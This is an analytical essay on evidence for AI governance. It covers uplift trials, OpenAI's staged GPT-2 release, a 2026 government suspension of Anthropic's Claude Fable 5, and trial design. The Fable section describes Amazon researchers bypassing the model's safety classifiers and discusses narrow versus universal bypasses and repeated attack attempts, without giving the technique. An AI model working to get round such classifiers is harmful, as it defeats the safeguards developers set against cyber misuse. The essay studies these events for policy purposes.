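For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They held the interviews in July and August 2025, while Active Site's volunteers were in the laboratory. The 16 studies discussed had a median of 110 participants, and seven examined misuse by attackers. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect the experience of outside researchers.

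Interviewees reported that companies sometimes change a model during a study without telling the researchers. One interviewee had designed a cybersecurity experiment around a model that could run code, then found that what appeared to be the same model was refusing more requests. If some participants get the old version and others the new one, the researchers no longer know what they are comparing. If everyone with access gets the new version at once, the comparison with the group without access remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product.

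Active Site added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its trial for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Fixing the versions in advance would have given a clearer answer about older models, but people outside the trial were already replacing those models.

People's skill with a model also changes over time. One interviewee said that a complete beginner might get little from a model but do much better after six months of practice. Similarly, in the medicine chatbot example, new users need time to find the dangerous uses. Another interviewee complained that researchers confuse how well people use AI today with how well they will use the same model in a few years. An eight-week trial measures only how well people use a model now, but a company deciding whether to release it needs to know how well they will use it later.

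Comparison groups that work normally without AI are also getting harder to find. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on testing AI-assisted people, describes software tasks that took people 8 hours without AI in 2024 and now take them 20, because they have grown used to AI. It also cites a METR survey in which 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI. If those are the tasks where AI helps most, the study will understate AI's effect.

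People who are used to AI may be the right comparison group for a trial of a restriction, since a new limit would apply to them. But using them as the comparison group can hide how much the danger grows over time, which one of Paskov's interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each year's model raises novices' success rate by a fifth, and each year's trial compares the new model with the previous one. Each trial would show only a 1.2-fold uplift, but after five years novices would succeed about 2.5 times as often as at the start.

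Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single uplift study can definitively assess a system's safety, and that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. That seems right, provided the studies do not share a weakness. Ten more trials with student novices would give a precise estimate of uplift for that group but would still leave open how much the models help trained biologists.

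Because models keep improving, uplift trials can more easily provide lasting reasons to restrict access than lasting reasons not to. If the trial had shown that mid-2025 models made novices far more capable, that finding would probably still hold, since later models give better advice. But a finding of little uplift can become outdated with the next release.

Active Site's result was already becoming outdated when it came out six months after the last session. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of novices in a physical laboratory using 2026 models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling such gaps by estimating how uplift rises with models' scores on standard tests, then predicting the uplift of each new model from its scores. Researchers would need several comparable trials of different models to estimate that relationship, but they have only one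 trial of novices doing full-length laboratory work.

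## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

Six years before the laboratory trial, OpenAI tried to learn how dangerous a language model was by releasing it in stages. The model, GPT-2, learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

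A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, cannot take them back or see what people do with them. OpenAI therefore published smaller, less fluent versions first:

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version (number of weights) | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

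In May OpenAI named this method "staged release" and said the pauses would give people time to study each version and evaluate the effects of releasing it. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected partners. In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

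### How OpenAI and its partners looked for harm

OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), describes a search for misuse in public online forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that some groups, such as those working for governments, are harder to monitor.

Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2. Cornell University tested whether people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect its text after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen kind of writing).

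Few other researchers could examine the full model. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, Shevlane argues that OpenAI relied more on monitoring for real misuse than on the research community. OpenAI prioritized limiting the model's spread over giving more researchers access. Many researchers objected that they could have helped by studying the model.

### Convincing text that software could only partly detect

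In an early Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles from the model's output, to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% describes GPT-2 with a human editor. It also doesn't measure how much work a larger model might save the editor by producing fewer bad articles.

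Researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions out of 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public.

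The averages alone do not show that the true increase was small. If 200 people rated each version and their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of nearly 0.6, almost as large as the previous increase of 0.65.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could use GPT-2, but not that any had, or that GPT-2 would be more useful to such a group than a volunteer writer. Researchers in the laboratory trial answered that kind of comparative question by giving half the participants no model.

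OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose GPT-2 generated 1,000 of a website's million posts. A detector that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would flag 950 generated posts and about 50,000 human ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would be generated. If the detector were 99.9% accurate on both kinds of post, half of the flagged posts would be generated, and at 99.99%, about nine in ten would be. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need accuracy in that range. It also found that larger models' text was harder to detect and that fine-tuning made detection less accurate.

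### What finding no misuse can show

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases.

How reassuring this is depends on how many cases OpenAI would have noticed. Suppose its monitoring had a 2% chance of noticing any given case. It would then miss all of N independent cases with probability 0.98ᴺ. As with robotaxi miles driven without a death, setting this probability to 5% gives the largest number of cases that the clean record does not exclude:

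0.98ᴺ = 0.05, so N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148

The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, 3/0.02, or 150. So if monitoring would detect 2% of cases but finds none, as many as about 150 could still have occurred. At a detection rate of 20%, this limit falls to about 13, and at 0.2% it rises to about 1,500.

The 2% figure is only an illustration, because nobody knew the true detection rate. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats, and its May list of factors in the release decision included "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". Such inferences may be sensible, but a count of zero can't show whether they are correct.

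The rate must also have varied with the kind of user. Monitors might notice half of the amateurs who boast on a public forum, so a clean record would be good evidence that very few amateurs were misusing GPT-2. If they would notice only one in a thousand government-backed operations, the upper limit for those is about 3,000, which is probably more than exist in the world, so we would learn almost nothing about them from the clean record. The calculation also works only if monitors have a separate chance of noticing each case. If one careful spammer ran fifty campaigns in the same way, monitors could easily miss them all.

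OpenAI could have estimated its detection rate by having a partner stage 100 harmless imitation campaigns without telling the monitors. If the monitors noticed two, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.24% to 7%. The limit on real cases would then be between about 43 and 1,250, depending on the true rate within that interval. This range would be valid only if the imitation campaigns were as well hidden as real ones.

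Even if OpenAI had known that nobody misused GPT-2 in those nine months, that would not have settled whether the full model was dangerous. Critics could have said that it never was, and OpenAI could have said that withholding it had kept people safe. There was no comparison group to test these explanations, because OpenAI could not both release the full model and withhold it over the same period. A lack of misuse with the smaller versions would also have been weak evidence about the full one, because OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more coherent.

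### The copy of August 2019

The restriction also depended on others not building the same model. OpenAI had said from the start that some researchers could build it, and hoped only to limit how many did and gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Several developers cooperated. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, chose not to release the large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar model. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his copy against OpenAI's wishes. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

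Later in August, two master's students at Brown University published their model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's code and, like OpenAI, collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google provided it. Their model had the same number of weights as the full GPT-2 and predicted text about as well on most of the standard tests.

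For more than two months after that, OpenAI kept withholding its full model while anyone could download a close substitute. People who wanted a model of that size for spam could use the substitute, so the delay in those months could have prevented little misuse. The substitute also changed what the monitoring measured, because any misuse in September could involve a full-sized model that OpenAI had not released.

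Leahy's decision shows that persuasion can work, but a restriction like this fails as soon as one capable group publishes. Suppose six groups can each replicate a model, and each has an 80% chance of keeping its copy private. If they decide independently, the chance that all six do so is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Each additional group lowers that chance further, even if it is just as cautious as the others.

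Gokaslan and colleagues argued for publishing on safety grounds, saying that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text from such models, so withholding them slowed down defenders. OpenAI's results partly support this argument, because its detectors became more accurate and robust when it trained them on text from larger models. But OpenAI had already published about 250,000 samples for each version and setting in May, which let outsiders build detectors without the full model. They could not, however, fine-tune the full model as an attacker would and test whether their detectors still worked.

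### Useful time or needless delay

People disagreed about the decision from the start. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the widely used Keras programming library, and others called the partial release an irresponsible publicity stunt that spread fear. It also noted that other researchers could not fully verify OpenAI's results. CSET recalls that machine-learning researchers were often critical, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that AI research can only progress sustainably if developers consider how people might misuse what they release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay from the AI teaching group fast.ai,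 made a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but left open whether OpenAI should release the model.

The replication strengthened some of these views and weakened others. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said the staged release had not been very useful because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned "all the fanfare". Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which had OpenAI as a member, called the staged release a useful experiment because it had brought researchers together to discuss publication.

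The strongest evidence that the staged release provided useful time is the research done during it. Between February and November, OpenAI and its partners produced the credibility ratings, the propaganda study and a public detector. They might have done much of this work even if OpenAI had released the full model immediately, but less of it would have been available when the model came out. Staged release also influenced other developers, as the Grover team's choices show, although CSET concluded that researchers did not agree on firm norms that year.

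It is harder to argue that the findings determined when OpenAI released the model. The Middlebury study confirmed one of OpenAI's fears, yet the company released the model anyway. It had not said in advance how much misuse, or what finding from a partner, would stop the release, so nobody can tell whether any realistic result would have stopped it. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had continued with its original plan in order to give the community an example of a complete staged release.

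Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, wrote in *GPT-2 five years later* (Clark, 2024) that the team had made "some very confident claims" about AI safety and policy. Willison (2024) quotes Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20, a 2,500th of the Brown estimate. No developer could have withheld that capability for long, but this doesn't settle whether the first few months of delay were worthwhile.

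Later developers tried other kinds of staging. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers in 2022 and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

In 2026 developers also restrict access to systems they keep on their own servers, as Anthropic does with the partner programme for its Mythos 5 model. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's teen mode gradually that August and September, according to MacRumors. Both companies can check their own records for misuse and withdraw access, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

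## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

On 12 June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone within hours.

Since April, Anthropic had given its Mythos models only to selected organisations because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restricted programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 American technology and financial firms and then added about 40 software companies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). These organisations were supposed to find and fix their own flaws before hackers found them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, called the first version "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

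On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards, and Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger ones. At launch, Fable 5's safety classifiers sent most questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to ARY News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with new Opus safeguards*.

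Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

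The two sides disagree about what happened next. A government official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that in a call at 1pm the company was given 90 minutes and was told no details of the threat. The export control letter arrived at 5:21pm, and by about 10pm both models were offline.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

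Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the "deemed export" standard, letting a foreign national use the model inside the United States counts as exporting it, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A German engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office, for example, would have needed a licence.

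Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and faced criminal and civil penalties for getting it wrong, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

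### Whether attackers gained anything new

Government officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter, and Amazon declined to share details of its discussions with governments. Most of the public evidence about the bypass therefore comes from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted, and from experts who defended it.

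As in the biology laboratory trial, the dispute was about uplift, but here the comparison was with other models. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could still use every other model on the market, so the suspension could protect people only from what Fable 5 did better than those models.

In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

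Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the Amazon report that Anthropic had given her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She also signed an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, which had more than 40 signatories within two days. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same ability, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Many of them work in cyber defence and had their own reasons to want the models back. But Amazon and the government both had the report and could rerun the comparison, so a false claim about it would have been risky.

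The signatories also made a stronger claim, quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This is harder to accept, because Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model, and Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He added that Amazon was not claiming to have got Fable 5 to do anything comparable.

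Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have unlocked, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. A better test would use the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and Opus 4.8 cannot. If Fable 5 still failed those tasks with the bypass, the bypass would be as harmless as Anthropic says. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability, but its published account includes no results for such tasks.

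The government's side has a reasonable argument that does not depend on Amazon's examples. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people can easily bypass those safeguards, the public version may be dangerous too. An administration official drew a similar distinction, telling Axios that other models did not count as threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

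The argument depends on the word "easily". Anthropic distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them. Testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release and found no universal bypass. If the total was 3,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one universal bypass per 1,000 hours. At that rate, outsiders who spent 100,000 hours trying could find as many as 100. Outsiders may be less skilled than the testers, but Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one. Nobody had reported one by the time the controls ended.

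### The new classifier and its cost

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but too little to help an attacker.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic might notice an account that triggered its classifier 99 times. More importantly, the 99% figure applies to one known technique. An attacker who reads that Anthropic has blocked it will look for another, and the figure doesn't measure how long that would take.

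The new classifier inconveniences people with harmless requests. Anthropic had expected its safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, and it acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more routine coding and debugging. Suppose that 1 session in 100,000 involves the technique, and that the classifier wrongly diverts an extra 1% of all sessions. In 10 million sessions, it would stop 99 of the 100 attempts and divert about 100,000 harmless sessions, or roughly 1,000 for each attempt it stopped. Those users would still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so the harm to each would be a weaker answer or some irritation.

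Anthropic did not publish the real increase. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding more restricted after 1 July and complained that the model refused basic questions about biology. The biology complaints are hard to interpret, because Fable 5 already diverted most such questions at launch and the new classifier targets a cybersecurity technique. Anthropic could measure the increase by running the old and new classifiers on the same random sample of requests and having people judge the requests that the two classified differently. A few days of traffic would be enough, because harmless requests are so common.

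The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's evaluation would be the most useful independent evidence in the case if outsiders could read it, but officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell what CAISI tried, for how long, or how often it succeeded. CAISI also belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. And because the reported verdict was the same for both sets of safeguards, it does not show that the new classifier made much difference.

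### Learned during the suspension, or because of it

Anthropic needed only Amazon's report and the weaker models to test whether those models could reproduce the results, so public access to Fable 5 made no difference to the test. In calls on 12 June, before the suspended models went offline, Anthropic officials had already told the administration that other models could do the same, and the later tests added detail.

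Anthropic could also have trained the classifier on its own servers while the public kept using Fable 5. Still, the threat of staying blocked probably sped up the repair, as with the age checks in Italy. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Anthropic says it moved quickly even though it thought the bypass was minor, and it had strong reasons to, with the model offline and a stock market listing ahead. But speeding up a repair does not produce evidence about danger.

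Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before 9 June, they could at least have argued about a score.

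The lessons of the suspension were mostly about the restriction itself. The suspension showed that an export control on foreign nationals works as a worldwide ban when a company cannot check nationality, and that Anthropic could carry out such a ban in under five hours. It also showed how easily other governments could lose access. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days.

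The suspension also interrupted the search for evidence, because outside researchers could not use the model to look for more bypasses. Chatham House notes that restricting foreign access also shuts out other countries' AI safety institutes, and argues that this weakens the evidence governments need. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to submit new bypasses. Anthropic could well learn more from 18 days of that programme than it did from the suspension, because the programme depends on people using the model.

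### Why nobody can count the attacks prevented

If cyberattacks fell in late June, we could not credit the suspension without knowing how many attacks would have happened with Fable 5 still available. Italy's block left Austria and France connected, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere on the same evening, so no country or group of users could serve as a comparison. The period before the suspension can't serve as a baseline either, because the public had had the model for only about three days.

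Eighteen days is also short compared with the time an attack can take. A hacker who used Fable 5 to find a flaw on 11 June might not exploit it until August, and the victim might not notice until October. Even then, investigators normally can't tell from the code used in an attack which model, if any, helped to write it, so they could easily blame Fable 5 for an attack planned with GPT-5.5, or the reverse. Undetected misuse raises the same problem here as it did with GPT-2.

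Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, so it could have searched the records from 9 to 12 June for anyone else using the bypass. A count of those users would have shown whether attackers had found the bypass before Amazon reported it, but not what they did with the results. Anthropic's account of the suspension does not include such a count.

Substitute models make the remaining effect very small. Suppose the world has 200 serious attacks in a typical 18 days, and Fable 5 would enable another 10. A count of independent events has a variance about equal to its average, so the number of 18-day periods needed both with and without the model is roughly:

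n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₀) / (λ₁ − λ₀)²

Here λ₁ is the average number of attacks per period with the model and λ₀ is the average number without it. If these are 210 and 200, n is about 32 periods, or some 19 months with the model and another 19 without it. If nine of the ten extra attacks would go ahead anyway with another model, the suspension prevents only one attack per period, so λ₀ becomes 209 and n rises to nearly 3,300 periods, or about 160 years with the model and another 160 without it. These figures assume that attackers, defenders and rival models otherwise stay the same, which they would not do even for 19 months.

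However, attackers could not have turned to other models for everything. According to AISI, a joint test it published with CAISI in July found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. Many models can do easy tasks like those in Amazon's report, but there were few or no substitutes for the hardest tasks, which only Mythos 5 could do. If the bypass had let attackers use the model for those tasks, the suspension could have prevented much more.

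The harm to defenders would have been easier to measure, because software fixes are frequent and dated. On 26 June some Glasswing partners regained access to Mythos 5 while others, including the foreign ones, did not. Researchers could have compared how quickly the two groups fixed known flaws before, during and after the suspension. The comparison would not have been randomised, because the government chose the first group for its own reasons, but it would have been better evidence than the competing assertions about whether defenders or attackers lost more.

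### The suspension as time for repair

When an inspector finds a frayed cable in a lift, the owner switches the lift off for three days and replaces the cable. The fault must be serious enough to justify the inconvenience, and the owner must be able to repair it and check that the repair worked. Nobody asks afterwards how many accidents the shutdown prevented.

Judging the suspension this way doesn't require a comparison group. If the repair takes equally long either way, the pause is worthwhile when the expected harm from each day the fault stays open, after allowing for substitutes, is greater than the daily loss from switching the model off. Officials have to estimate that harm beforehand by testing the fault, but they don't have to detect a fall in attacks.

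The fault was specific, and Anthropic says the new classifier fixed it. It is much less clear that the fault was serious. If eight other models could do the same work, h was close to zero, while c included the loss of access for a user base that Anthropic put at hundreds of millions of people. On the public evidence, the 18-day suspension looks hard to justify, though the government may have had other evidence that it kept secret.

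Officials did not have Anthropic's full results on 12 June, though, and they had good reason not to rely on a company's word about its own product. A pause of two or three days to rerun Amazon's tests on other models would have been much easier to defend. If the government had allowed it, Anthropic might also have kept Fable 5 available for everything except coding and sent coding requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready.

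A repair also needs a standard for deciding when it is finished. Officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, and many experts say no company knows how to build those. Under that standard the suspension would never have ended. On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the controls, and whether the ability that worried him was unique to these models (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). When Lutnick did lift the controls, he cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A company could make those promises whether or not it had fixed the bypass.

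The need to repair Fable 5's safeguards does not explain the suspension of Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos 5 fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from vetted partners. The government was concerned about who those partners were. Weeks earlier, it had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, reportedly a South Korean firm that officials suspected of links to China, and Anthropic had complied. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

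Lutnick's letter of 26 June fits this reading. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He restored Mythos 5 only to listed organisations and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

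## How to design a trial whose result both sides would accept

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, nobody had said what evidence would be enough to bring it back. In the medicine chatbot example, the regulator and the company have time before their trial to agree on what evidence would be enough. They plan to switch off the chatbot's dose answers for some users and leave them on for others, and each side wants a result the other will have to accept.

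### Predictions in writing

Before the trial, each side writes down the result it expects and how it would interpret other results. Suppose the regulator predicts half as many overdoses in the restricted group, and the company predicts no difference. The company also thinks that fewer overdose reports would prove nothing, because users who leave for another chatbot stop reporting to this one. If the company says this before the trial, the two sides can count hospital admissions in both groups instead, and the regulator won't suspect that the objection is an excuse made up after the results came in.

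Both sides should also list the reasons they would give for dismissing a result they didn't like. The regulator might say that users had saved old answers, and the company might say that publicity about the trial had made everyone careful. For each objection, they can then change the design to address it or agree to accept the result despite it. Someone can still raise a new objection later, but everyone will see that it is new.

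Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar document, a "Validity Case", for institutions that use AI to judge people, such as employers. The institution states its claim, its evidence and what it will do if the evidence fails, such as narrowing or withdrawing the claim. The regulator would likewise say in advance what it will do if overdoses do not fall.

Psychologists call it adversarial collaboration when opponents design a study together, usually with a neutral arbiter. In the 1980s Gary Latham had found that people performed as well with goals a manager assigned as with goals they had helped to set, while Miriam Erez had found that assigned goals worked worse. The two then ran joint experiments, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and published them in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from the instructions, because Latham's experimenters had explained why they were assigning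 a goal, while Erez's had stated it curtly.

A company restricting answers about drug doses might replace them with a bare refusal, or with an explanation and a pharmacist's phone number. Overdoses could fall with one and not the other, so the two sides need to agree on the exact wording of the refusal.

The method depends on both sides wanting to know the answer. A company that profits from delay can join the design meetings and object to everything.

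### The smallest effect that matters

In the earlier example, the limit was worth having only if it prevented at least a tenth of the overdoses. That threshold comes from comparing the cost of overdoses with the cost of losing answers about doses. Suppose an overdose does £20,000 of harm. With 1 overdose per 10,000 users over eight weeks, the expected harm is £2 per user. If losing the answers costs the average user 20p over the same period, the limit must prevent a tenth of the harm to break even. Someone who puts the harm of an overdose at £40,000 would set the threshold at a twentieth. If the two sides cannot agree on one figure, they can at least write down both before they see the data.

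The company cannot prove its case just by failing to find an effect, since a small enough trial will usually fail to find one. It needs an equivalence test, which asks whether the effect is too small to matter. The whole confidence interval must lie within an agreed margin, here from 10% fewer overdoses to about 10% more. For example:

- An interval from 6% fewer to 5% more passes, and the company has shown what it claimed.
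- An interval from 8% fewer to 2% fewer also passes. The limit prevents some overdoses, but too few to justify it.
- An interval from 30% fewer to 15% more fails, although the difference is not statistically significant.

(Drug regulators often use a 90% interval for this, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at 5%. The 95% interval is stricter.)

Passing takes a lot of data. If each group has about E overdoses, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between them is √(2/E). On the same scale the margin is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and the estimate itself will be within 1.28 standard errors of the truth 80% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing when the limit truly does nothing, we therefore need:

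(1.96 + 1.28) × √(2/E) = 0.105

This gives an E of about 1,900 overdoses, or 19 million users, per group. The regulator needed only 480,000 users per group to detect a halving. With a margin of 30%, the company would need about 165 overdoses, or 1.65 million users, per group. A company with a true claim about a rare harm can therefore have far more trouble proving it than a regulator with a true claim of a large benefit. Both sides should know this before they decide what happens after an inconclusive result.

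### What to randomise

The simplest unit to assign is the individual user. But if a restricted user can ask an unrestricted flatmate to look up a dose, it is better to assign whole households. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit to match how participants affect one another. Larger units reduce precision, as with the year groups in Bradford.

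When a rule has to apply to everyone at once, a trial can switch it on and off and compare the periods, as Sweden did with speed limits. Sweden imposed its first temporary limits outside towns over Christmas 1960, after fatal accidents rose that November. A government committee ran experiments with temporary limits on rural roads in 1961 and 1962, according to *Some investigations on the relationship between road accidents and estimated traffic* (Erlander, Gustavsson and Lárusson, 1969).

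The accident counts are public and come with R, a free statistics program. R Documentation's *Effect of Swedish Speed Limits on Accidents* describes an experiment covering 92 days in each of 1961 and 1962, with each day in 1962 matched to a comparable day in 1961. The authorities enforced a speed limit on some days and set none on others. According to R Documentation's *Swedish Speed Limit Data*, the limit was 90 or 100 kilometres an hour, and the counts are of injury accidents reported to the police.

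On the 115 days without a limit there were 2,660 accidents, or 23.1 a day. On the 69 days with a limit there were 1,305, or 18.9 a day, which is a daily rate 18% lower. If accidents happened independently and at a steady rate, the 95% interval for that reduction would run from 13% to 23%.

That raw comparison ignores the matching, which can remove the effect of growing traffic. Let L be the number by which the limit multiplies accidents, and G the growth in accidents between the two years that would have happened anyway. On matched days with a limit only in 1962, accidents change by a factor of G × L. On matched days with a limit only in 1961, they change by G / L. Dividing one by the other gives:

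(G × L) / (G / L) = L²

Dividing one factor by the other cancels out the growth. If accidents would have grown by 5% and the limit prevents 15%, the two factors are 1.05 × 0.85 = 0.8925 and 1.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.235. The first divided by the second is 0.7225, whose square root is 0.85, which matches the 15% reduction.

Matching does not remove every problem, because the days with a limit tended to come in blocks, and a rainy week or a holiday could affect many of them together. The 184 days therefore contain less information than 184 independent days would. If this and other differences between days tripled the variance expected from chance alone, the interval around the 18% reduction would widen to about 8% to 27%.

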